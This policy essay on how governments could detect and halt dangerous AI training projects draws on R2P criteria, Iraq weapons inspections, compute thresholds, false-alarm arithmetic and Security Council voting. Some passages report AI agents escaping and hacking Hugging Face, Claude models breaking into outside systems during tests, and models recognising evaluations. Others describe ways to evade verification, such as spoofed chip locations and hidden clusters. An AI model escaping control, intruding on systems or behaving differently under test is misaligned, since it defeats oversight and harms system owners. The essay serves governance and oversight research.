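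A government that creates a stop power can also repeal it. Congress could do so as readily as it had passed the law, perhaps when a rival country seemed about to take the lead. If a treaty also required the power, repeal would put the United States in breach, and the other parties would at least have grounds to respond.

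## Setting the threshold for action

Whoever has the power to stop AI projects, whether a national regulator or an international council, needs to know when to use it. Governments have already tried to settle in general terms when force is justified to prevent a catastrophe. In 2005, UN members adopted the Responsibility to Protect (R2P), a commitment to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, but they left out the criteria for using force that its designers had written.

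### Six criteria, then five, then none

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's approval, five years after the Council failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked UN members how they would respond to another Rwanda if they considered humanitarian intervention an unacceptable assault on sovereignty. Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) to answer him. ICISS's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) gave six criteria for military intervention: right authority, just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects.

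The threshold itself is just cause, which requires large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, "actual or apprehended". The twelve commissioners declined to put a number on "large scale" because they expected few cases to cause real disagreement. They excluded some grounds for invasion, including systematic racial discrimination and military coups, though these might justify sanctions. They accepted force before any killing had begun if there was clear evidence that killing was likely, because states would otherwise have to wait for a genocide to start before they could act.

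Most of the other criteria limit what a state with a just cause may do. Its main purpose must be to end or avert the suffering, though the commissioners accepted that it would probably have other motives. Milder measures must have failed, or there must be reasonable grounds to think they would fail. The operation must be the smallest that will achieve that purpose, with a reasonable chance of succeeding and not making things worse. ICISS thought no body was better suited than the Security Council to authorize it.

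Annan's High-level Panel, which also concluded that the Council could authorize preventive force, shortened the list to five criteria in *A more secure world* (United Nations, 2004): seriousness of threat, proper purpose, last resort, proportional means and balance of consequences. It left out right authority because it was addressing the Council itself. The panel also widened the threshold from massacres to any sufficiently clear and serious harm to "State or human security", which could include harm from a weapons program or, arguably, an AI project. It wanted the Council and the General Assembly to adopt the criteria in formal resolutions. It hoped that Council members would then agree more often and that fewer states would bypass the Council, but it did not expect "push-button predictability".

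World leaders did not adopt these criteria when they met in New York in September 2005. Paragraph 138 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005) makes each state responsible for protecting its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, the leaders say they are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis", if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their people. The list of crimes partly reflects the just cause criterion, and the reference to peaceful means partly reflects last resort, but the paragraphs contain no test of intention, proportion or likely success.

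### A duty to act and a licence to invade

The United States did not want criteria to limit its freedom to act or oblige it to intervene. In a letter to other delegations on 30 August, the US Mission to the United Nations (2005) argued that the response to a particular case "cannot be pre-determined in the abstract". It denied that the UN, the Council or any state had a legal obligation to intervene, and proposed replacing a "shared responsibility" to act with a statement that governments "stand ready" to do so. It also wanted to keep the option of acting without the Council.

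Weaker states feared that criteria would give strong states a licence to invade. *The Responsibility to Protect and the Problem of Military Intervention* (Bellamy, 2008) describes a widespread suspicion, especially among the mostly developing countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, that R2P was a "Trojan horse" for unilateral intervention. India's ambassador said in April 2005 that discussing R2P should not lend legitimacy to a right of humanitarian intervention. Some powerful states shared the worry. China had insisted that the Security Council decide all questions of force, and Russian diplomats argued that R2P could undermine the UN Charter.

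If an agreement defines when force is justified, a state able to use force may worry that it is being ordered to act, and a state that might be the target may worry that others are being permitted to attack it. In an AI treaty, the United States and China would have both worries, because each has data centres that the other could strike.

### Whether criteria change decisions

The Council never adopted the criteria, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. Their best-known advocate is Gareth Evans, who co-chaired ICISS and sat on the High-level Panel. In *When is it right to fight?* (Evans, 2004), he objected to states using force against threats that were neither actual nor imminent when those states alone judged whether the threats existed. The Japan Times' *Intervention based on rules* (2005) argued that without a new consensus, people would judge the Council by contradictory standards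 and unauthorized interventions would become more likely.

Bellamy thinks states are unlikely to agree on criteria and that advocates exaggerate their usefulness. The response to the Rwandan genocide supports his view. ICISS records that some permanent members of the Security Council knew Rwandan officials were planning genocide, and the Council still refused to act. A treaty had defined genocide since 1948, so the Council already had a threshold. US officials avoided the word for weeks, partly because they worried that using it might commit the government to act. A Hoover Institution critique of the panel's report argues more generally that the panel treated real disagreements as problems of vocabulary and ignored the incentives that move states.

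R2P language can even help those who oppose action. E-International Relations' *From the ICISS Report to the 2005 World Summit* cites Bellamy's view that it did so in the debate over Darfur, where governments could say that the primary responsibility still lay with Sudan. In August 2006 the Council invoked R2P in a resolution to send UN troops to Darfur, but asked for Sudan's consent, and Sudan refused.

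The wording did matter after Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar in May 2008. France cited R2P when it asked the Council to authorize delivering aid by force. ICISS had counted natural disasters as a just cause for intervention if the government did not cope or call for help, but the 2005 text covers only the four crimes. China, Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa objected, and the Council authorized nothing. China might have vetoed the plan under any wording, but the narrower text made its position easier to defend. An AI treaty would need to avoid the same gap, because a developer who loses control of a system may have committed no crime.

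Others judge R2P more generously because they expect less of it. Edward Luck, then the UN's special adviser on R2P, admitted in *Growing Pains or Early Promise?* (2010) that there was so far "more promise than practice". Jennifer Welsh, who later held the same post, regards R2P as a duty to consider atrocities and possible responses, with the choice of response left open. By that measure it has done fairly well. *Responsibility to Protect Turns Ten* reports that China came to call it a "prudential norm" and to accept force "as a last resort", and the Council authorized force to protect civilians in Libya in 2011. *Revisiting the “Responsibility to Protect”* likewise credits R2P with some indirect influence, but finds no prospect that states will ever agree on precise, usable criteria for humanitarian force.

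An agreed threshold therefore seems able to put a case on the agenda and make some excuses harder to offer, but it has not made unwilling governments act.

### Rules, standards and what they set off

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. Once the police know how fast a car was going, there is little left to decide about speeding, but somebody has to judge whether the driver was careful. A ceiling on training compute is a rule, while "large-scale loss of life" is a standard.

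Rules based on a numerical threshold fail when the number no longer matches the danger. Harmless projects then exceed the threshold while dangerous ones fall below it, and anyone with a reason to avoid scrutiny will aim just under it. People can also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, then spent years disputing whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, because seismic readings left the size of an explosion uncertain.

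A standard can still cover the danger when technology changes, but it fails when the people applying it disagree or have an interest in the answer. Finke, writing about the conditions for relaxing a cap on AI training, finds that the more accurately a condition captures the real risk, the harder it generally is to check. Finke also expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition that lets them resume work, whatever its purpose. They would presumably work as hard to avoid triggering action against them.

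A trigger can either impose a measure as soon as its condition is met or only start a decision about whether to act. With an automatic trigger, governments can't avoid acting by refusing to use a word, as they did in 1994 when they would not call the killings in Rwanda genocide. But nobody has a chance to stop a mistake, and one faulty estimate could start a war. A trigger that only starts a decision lets governments weigh doubts about the evidence, but it can fail through delay, as when the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council.

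These choices are linked because an automatic trigger needs a rule, whereas a standard requires someone to judge whether the case meets it. A sensible design would attach crude, automatic triggers to measures that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as a demand for inspection or a temporary hold on chip deliveries. A strike would require someone to decide by applying a standard to evidence about the particular project.

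### Possible triggers for AI

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, relies mainly on rules. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that existed before the treaty, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The draft therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance.

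The draft treaty's compute thresholds are acknowledged guesses, deliberately set low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. A run slightly above the ceiling would therefore break the treaty while resembling many runs that harmed nobody. The breach would be a good reason to halt and inspect the run, but only weak evidence that someone is about to produce superintelligence, although the draft presumes that this is the aim.

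A concentration of chips can trigger action before training starts. The draft requires governments to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be impractically slow for a banned run. The limit is high enough to spare nearly all hobbyists. But it measures only what a cluster could do, and a real weather centre might well own more than 16 such chips. Failing to declare them could justify an inspection, but hardly anything harsher.

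Tested capabilities are the most direct measure of the actual danger. A treaty could, for example, set the threshold at a model that can do most of the work of AI research. But a model can be tested only after someone has built it, and a government hiding a project will not hand over its model. Even willing developers struggle with such tests. Anthropic gave uncertain results as one reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

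Incidents are the easiest trigger to agree on, because the harm is visible. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, when they hacked Hugging Face, would have met almost any definition of such a trigger. But an incident trigger affects developers who report their accidents the most, and a secret project can hide its own. It suits dangers that give warning by causing smaller harms first. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, the first serious incident could leave no one able to respond.

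### How a fixed number decays

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The draft cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. On that assumption, a run of C FLOP carried out t years from now matches a run of C × 3ᵗ FLOP today. For a run at the draft's ceiling three years from now, the sum is:

10²⁴ × 3³ = 27 × 10²⁴ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

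The treaty's limit would still be 10²⁴ FLOP, but a developer who trained up to it would get a model that takes 27 times as much compute today. To hold capability constant, the members would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by then.

The lower limits also weaken over time. After a little over four years, a model trained with 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would match the capability of one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen H100s now need two years to train a model at the ceiling, but in three years they could train an equally capable one in 27 days.

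The threefold rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halves every 5 to 14 months, which over three years means a reduction of between about 6-fold and nearly 150-fold. Progress also comes in jumps. They estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the requirement 7.2-fold by itself, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms to try to slow the rate at which its limits become outdated, and it lets its Director-General lower them in an emergency. Finke's agreement caps only compute, and Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under it. Another option would be to lower the ceiling by two-thirds each year unless the members vote to keep it. Developers would then know in advance which of their plans would become illegal. But a fixed schedule could not account for a sudden advance,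 and if the ceiling kept falling it would eventually cover ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues do not think governments should monitor.

### Applying the R2P criteria to the mountain site

Just cause is the hardest criterion to apply to the site in the mountains. ICISS allowed anticipatory force on clear evidence of likely mass killing. Before a massacre, that evidence might include militias, lists of victims and earlier killings by the same people. There are no earlier killings by a superintelligence to cite as evidence. The High-level Panel wanted preventive action to rest on evidence of "both capability and specific intent", but the engineers at the site may only want to make money and could cause harm because they are wrong about what they are building.

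Weighing the size of the possible harm does not solve this. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of future AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. That is well short of "likely", but with eight billion people alive it amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Even if a particular training run had only a one in a thousand chance of producing superintelligence, and superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be 800,000, comparable to that of the Rwandan genocide. A threshold based on expected deaths would therefore permit action on the slightest suspicion, while one based on probability would almost never permit it.

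Treaty members can partly avoid the problem by making the forbidden activity itself the trigger for action, much as the Security Council did with Iran's uranium enrichment. The members would have judged the danger when they signed, so nobody would have to estimate the odds of extinction during a crisis. A government that never signed could still reject that judgement, and whether there was just cause to act against it would remain an open question.

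The criterion of right intention applies only partly here. ICISS accepted mixed motives and treated collective action and the support of neighbouring countries as reassuring signs. A rival AI power that destroyed the site would also remove a competitor. A fair test of its purpose would be whether it had stopped comparable work at home.

The last-resort criterion applies well to AI, even with three weeks left to act. ICISS allowed states to skip milder measures if they had reasonable grounds for believing those measures would have failed. MIRI's draft is looser because it waives the earlier steps in any time-sensitive situation, without requiring such grounds. An AI treaty could adopt the ICISS wording.

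The principle of proportionality also applies to AI, provided it means doing the minimum necessary. If cutting the power line would stop the training run, bombing the building is unnecessary. ICISS added that force should match the size of the original provocation. That standard is dangerous here because almost any attack looks small compared with human extinction.

The criterion of reasonable prospects would rule out force against the countries most likely to build superintelligence. ICISS concluded that it would probably preclude military action against any permanent member of the Security Council, or any other major power, because a major war would be hard to avoid. The commissioners answered the charge of double standards by saying that being unable to intervene everywhere is no reason not to intervene anywhere. That is a good answer for massacres, since people rescued in one country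 stay rescued whatever happens in another, but it is weaker for superintelligence. Destroying the mountain site would make the world little safer if a project that nobody dared to attack finished the same work a few months later.

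## Establishing that the threshold has been crossed

A government that wants to bomb the mountain site is a poor judge of what is inside it, especially if the strike would also set back a competitor. The suspect's allies and customers have the opposite bias. A separate body should therefore establish the facts and leave the response to whoever has the power to decide it. Investigators who also had to choose the response might soften a finding to avoid a war, much as the IAEA's governors put off reporting Iran to the UN Security Council.

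Such a fact-finder needs access to buildings, records and people without asking a council member for permission each time. It needs staff who can tell a training run from a weather simulation, and most people with that skill work for AI companies. It also needs protection from the governments that pay for it. The first UN inspectors in Iraq relied on staff lent by governments, and in 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used their operation to spy on Iraq. The Security Council replaced them with inspectors employed by the UN.

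The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the measure, from reasonable suspicion for an inspection to strong evidence from several sources for a strike. Investigators can help by stating what they found, how confident they are and why, since "violation" alone could mean anything from a missing form to a hidden data centre.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had deceived inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. From December 1998 it had no inspectors. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave it a last chance to cooperate, and inspections resumed on 27 November under UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. By the end of February its teams had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site.

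On 27 January, in *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003), Blix told the UN Security Council that Iraq was letting inspectors in but not explaining what became of its old weapons. An Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed, which left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unaccounted for. Iraq also said it had destroyed 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991 but offered no convincing evidence. Blix would not presume either way about whether the weapons still existed.

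The American and British governments were much more certain. A British dossier of September 2002 said that Iraq could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the Council that Iraq had at least 100 tons of chemical agent, was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories, and was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium.

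The inspectors checked these claims. On 7 March, Blix reported in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003) that they had found food-testing vehicles and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no mobile weapons laboratories. Searches with ground-penetrating radar had found no underground weapons plants. Iraq had begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had destroyed 34 so far. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the same meeting that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic and that the tubes were probably not for enrichment.

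Blix wanted months to finish the inspections. On 7 March, Britain, the United States and Spain put forward a draft resolution that allowed ten days, reproduced in the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Under the draft, Iraq would have failed its final test unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. Britain and the United States could have vetoed that conclusion, so the draft in effect let Iraq's accusers decide whether it had failed. The draft never came to a vote. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the war began the next day, as Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*. The United States and Britain based their legal case for the war on earlier resolutions.

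The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that there had been no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear program the same year. The team found only a small number of old chemical munitions. The story of the mobile laboratories had come mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany. German intelligence had not let the CIA question him, and he later admitted to lying.

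Part of the error was treating "unaccounted for" as "hidden". Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and could not prove it afterwards. A government that shut down an illegal AI project and wiped the disks could be in the same position.

Washington and London gave the Council their own intelligence conclusions on Iraq, but not enough of their sources for anyone to check them. When inspectors searched a site and found nothing, the two governments could treat this as proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. Blix told the Council he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors. An AI treaty could let inspectors use national intelligence to decide where to look, but allow a formal finding only on evidence they had checked themselves. To check it, they would sometimes have to see secret sources in confidence.

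Inspectors can be wrong too. Before 1991, the IAEA visited Iraq regularly but missed most of a large nuclear weapons program because it looked only at sites Iraq had declared. A fact-finder may also depend on threats from the governments whose influence it has to resist. Blix thought that strong outside pressure had probably helped his teams get prompt access in 2002.

### How members end an investigation

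Russia has twice used its veto to shut down investigations that embarrassed it or a partner. In 2015 it voted to create the Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. On 24 October 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, although eleven members voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Two days later its investigators blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

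In November Russia vetoed a one-year extension of the inquiry into chemical weapons in Syria. UN News' *Security Council fails at fresh attempt to renew panel investigating chemical weapons* reported that Russia then vetoed an extension of only 30 days, on the day the mandate ran out. That draft had twelve votes in favor, according to CGTN's *UN fails to adopt resolution on Syrian chemical weapons inquiry*. Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun. This was a real weakness in their work, but closing the inquiry did not fix it.

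The North Korea panel ended in much the same way. Its experts had reported since 2009 on how well states were applying UN sanctions. In March 2024, thirteen Security Council members voted to renew it, China abstained and Russia vetoed. Weeks earlier, the panel had said it was investigating reported arms transfers between Moscow and Pyongyang (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions*). The sanctions stayed in force (Lederer, 2024, Associated Press), so states still had to obey them, but the Council no longer had the panel's experts to report violations.

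Both bodies needed regular renewal. An expiry date is a sensible limit on permission to use force, but putting one on an investigator's mandate gives every veto holder a chance to end it. An investigator's mandate should continue until a large majority votes to end it, and its budget should be set several years ahead.

Other governments found replacements. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the convention's own organization name perpetrators, and its new team produced the finding on Ltamenah that later led to Syria losing its vote. In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a team to monitor the sanctions on North Korea. Moscow can more easily dismiss that team as a group of opponents. A fact-finding body for AI created by a vote of a treaty's full membership would be harder to dismiss, and no single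 state could veto its existence.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an independent fact-finder with good instruments will accuse mostly innocent people if violators are rare. Suppose 2 of 200 large computing facilities hide a prohibited training run. A test catches 95 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average it flags 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 guilty sites and 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore

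1.9 / (1.9 + 9.9) ≈ 16%

A minister who hears that the test is "95 percent accurate" could easily order a strike on a site that probably has not crossed the threshold. Running a second test with the same error rates on only the flagged sites reduces this risk if its errors are independent of the first test's.

| Stage | Guilty sites | Innocent sites | Chance that a remaining site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
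| Before testing | 2 | 198 | 1% |
| Flagged by one test | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| Flagged by both tests | 1.8 | 0.5 | 78% |

Requiring both tests to agree lets more violators escape. One test misses 5 percent of them, while the two-test rule misses almost 10 percent. Even under that rule, only 78 percent of flagged sites would be real violators, so about one in every five strikes would hit an innocent site.

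The independence of the tests matters more than their number. If both rely on electricity use, an aluminium smelter that triggers one will probably trigger the other. Suppose half of the innocent sites that fail the first test also fail the second. About five innocent sites would then fail both, instead of 0.5 if the tests were independent, and a site that failed both would have only a 27 percent chance of being guilty. Similarly, several governments believed that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, but they were relying largely on the same defector.

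Missing chips and a closed gate already make the mountain site more suspect than one picked at random from a list of 200. If those facts put the chance of guilt at one in four, failing a single test would raise it to 86 percent. But that starting figure is a judgement, and in 2003 Iraq's record of deceit led many people to set theirs too high.

### What inspectors could check about AI

Chips are the easiest thing to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking them from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run over many buildings. Inspectors could start almost at once by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. They might confirm the rough location of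 future chips from how fast the chips answer signals from servers around the world, though a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply.

Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. Operators could log all the work on their chips, and inspectors could re-run samples of it to check the log. If the log proved accurate, the operator would still have to show that too few chip-hours were unaccounted for to complete a banned run. But the re-runs need a computer that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve. They see more promise in slowing the data links between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

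Power use helps inspectors find very large sites but is much less useful near the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. By the draft's figures, about 560 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three weeks, and with cooling they would need roughly a megawatt, which a factory could easily hide. The new power line in the mountains suggests a larger site, but a weather centre would also need power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use electricity consumption to tell training from other work if a capable state were trying to disguise it.

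That makes witnesses important. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well, and these can reveal things that meters can't. The engineer who left the mountain project might know what the model is for. But the Iraqi defector was also an engineer who claimed inside knowledge, so the fact-finder should question such a witness directly and look for someone else who can confirm the account. Witnesses still inside the country may be afraid to talk. UNMOVIC asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on its terms by 7 March.

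Some violations could escape all these methods. A few researchers can work out a better training algorithm without a large cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research limits, which may fail against a small, loyal team. Dangerous use of an existing model is also hard to detect, because it requires no new training run. Inspectors would have to know where every copy was running, which is hopeless once people have downloaded the model. Scher and Thiergart's best answer is to keep models from leaving secure data centres.

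Most of the verification methods covered in a 2024 review still needed years of development. Until better methods exist, it would be wise to tie a treaty's most severe measures to things inspectors can establish, such as undeclared chips and refused inspections. An accusation of secret research would usually be one government's word against another's.

### When the developer cooperates

Access to a developer's records does not guarantee that investigators can tell whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. While assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator, it found transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a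 wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so confidence in the result depends partly on the family of models under investigation.

In October 2026 METR examined a harder question, whether the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models (ones that pursue aims their makers did not intend) was low as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as the company had said, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently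 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk. Material missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

That answer would be of little use to a council trying to determine whether a trigger had been met. It supports letting the July models run, but it will stop being reassuring as models improve. The models may also behave differently when inspected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

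Anthropic has since given a METR team much more access, which *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published five days before the October review, described as "employee-like access". METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So even with Anthropic's help, and months after the fact, the evaluators could not determine whether the models had crossed the company's own threshold.

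Outsiders cannot easily check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, partly so that outside scientists can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. An authorizing body would also need to publish its evidence, but details that prove a violation could teach others how to repeat it. The Security Council faced this problem in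 December 2002, when its permanent members received Iraq's full weapons declaration and the ten elected members got a version without the sensitive technical passages. If an AI council did the same, the states leading in AI would see all the evidence, and the others would have to vote based on a redacted version.

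## Choosing who must agree and who can block

After the fact-finder reports on the mountain site, a group of governments has to vote on what to do, under rules that set how many must agree and who can block a decision.

### Five honest members

Suppose five governments judge each case honestly and their mistakes are independent. Each recognizes a real danger 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm over a harmless project 10 percent of the time. If any one of them may act alone, the group misses a real danger only if all five governments do, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But the probability that all five clear a harmless project is only 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the group would wrongly act against about 41 percent of harmless projects.

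If the rule requires three votes, the chance of acting on a real danger is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five members recognize it:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three members out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. The same method gives the rest of the table.

| Votes needed to act | Real dangers acted on | Harmless projects acted against |
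|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.97% | 41% |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 8% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.05% |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% |

When violators are rare, many of the projects targeted under a three-of-five rule will be harmless, as will many of those that inspectors' tests flag, so the rule is a weaker compromise than it looks. If only one suspect in a hundred is guilty, 47 percent of the actions taken under the rule would hit a harmless project. Requiring a fourth vote would cut that to 6 percent. A group might accept 47 percent for an inspection, but hardly for a strike.

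The Security Council does badly on the same assumptions. Fifteen such members who needed nine votes and had no vetoes would act on 98 percent of real dangers and almost never on a false one. If each of the five permanent members blocked action whenever it failed to see the danger, the Council would act on only 33 percent of real dangers. It would do better if permanent members abstained when unsure. But if members judged honestly, the veto would do little except stop the Council from acting when it should.

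### Votes that follow interests

Governments do not vote independently of one another. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) finds that China cast all fifteen of its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia. The United States has most often used its veto to protect Israel. Between 1974 and 1981 Britain, France and the United States, which had strong economic ties with South Africa, jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on that country and its occupation of Namibia.

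A majority rule can tolerate one biased member, but unanimity and a rule that lets any one member act cannot. If one of the five is an ally of the suspect and always votes no, the three-vote rule catches 82 percent of real dangers instead of 94, and with two such allies it catches 51 percent. Under unanimity, a single ally reduces the figure to zero. A rival that always votes to act raises the three-vote rule's rate of false action from 0.9 to 5 percent, and two such rivals raise it to 27 percent. If any one member may act, the rival attacks every time.

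Additional votes, like repeated tests, add less information when they rely on the same evidence. If the five governments all believe or all doubt the same defector, every rule in the table gives the same result as asking one government.

The UN's founders had reasons for the veto other than accuracy. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any council member could block action, and the UN Charter narrowed that right to five states. The governments that sponsored the Charter argued that these five could not be expected to accept a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". The veto also keeps the Security Council from ordering action against a great power, which could start the kind of war the UN was meant to prevent. Anyone who wants to remove the veto for AI has to answer that argument, as the United States did when it tried to remove the veto for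 atomic energy.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, and license and inspect the rest. It was an early attempt at advance authorization, because the treaty would fix penalties beforehand for violations that included possessing a bomb, separating material for one, seizing one of the authority's plants, and running a dangerous project without a licence.

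Baruch saw that the penalties would mean little if one of the five powers could block them. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission, though he wanted to remove the veto only for atomic matters. His main reason was that he thought there would be too little time for a long debate about punishment. A state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, perhaps sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

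Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that states would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. In July Gromyko rejected the American plan. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, stresses that the new authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States commanded the majority. That complaint had substance, because the General Assembly leaned towards the West between 1946 and 1965, and in that period the Soviet Union often used its veto while the United States never did, according to Security Council Report.

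On 30 December, the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing the veto ban, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko objected that the plan violated the Charter (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union vetoed it there in June 1948, fourteen months before testing its first atomic bomb.

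The dispute over the veto was probably not decisive. Stalin already had a bomb project and wanted American weapons gone first. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Dean Acheson, a senior American official who had overseen an earlier draft without the penalties, thought the demand for automatic punishment did harm and achieved nothing. Punishing a great power meant war whether or not the treaty allowed a veto, and the demand gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse.

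The United States also gave up little by offering to renounce a veto it did not yet need. It cast its first veto in March 1970, after decolonization had changed the UN's membership, and has cast more since then than any other country. A government that proposes majority rule while it is sure of a majority has not shown that it would accept the rule after losing that majority. The plan also asked the country that was behind to stop, while the leader kept its bombs until it was satisfied. An American proposal to halt AI development could easily have the same two faults.

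### A veto that protects the measure

In 2015 diplomats negotiating over Iran's nuclear program got around the veto without changing the UN Charter. That July the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear agreement and provided for lifting the Council's earlier sanctions. The resolution also included a reverse veto, which diplomats called "snapback". Under a reverse veto, a measure takes effect unless the body votes to stop it.

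Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". If the Council did not pass a resolution within thirty days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old sanctions returned. According to a draft reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, members had ten days to propose such a resolution. If nobody did, the Council's president had to propose one, so supporters of Iran could not halt the thirty-day countdown by keeping the matter off the agenda.

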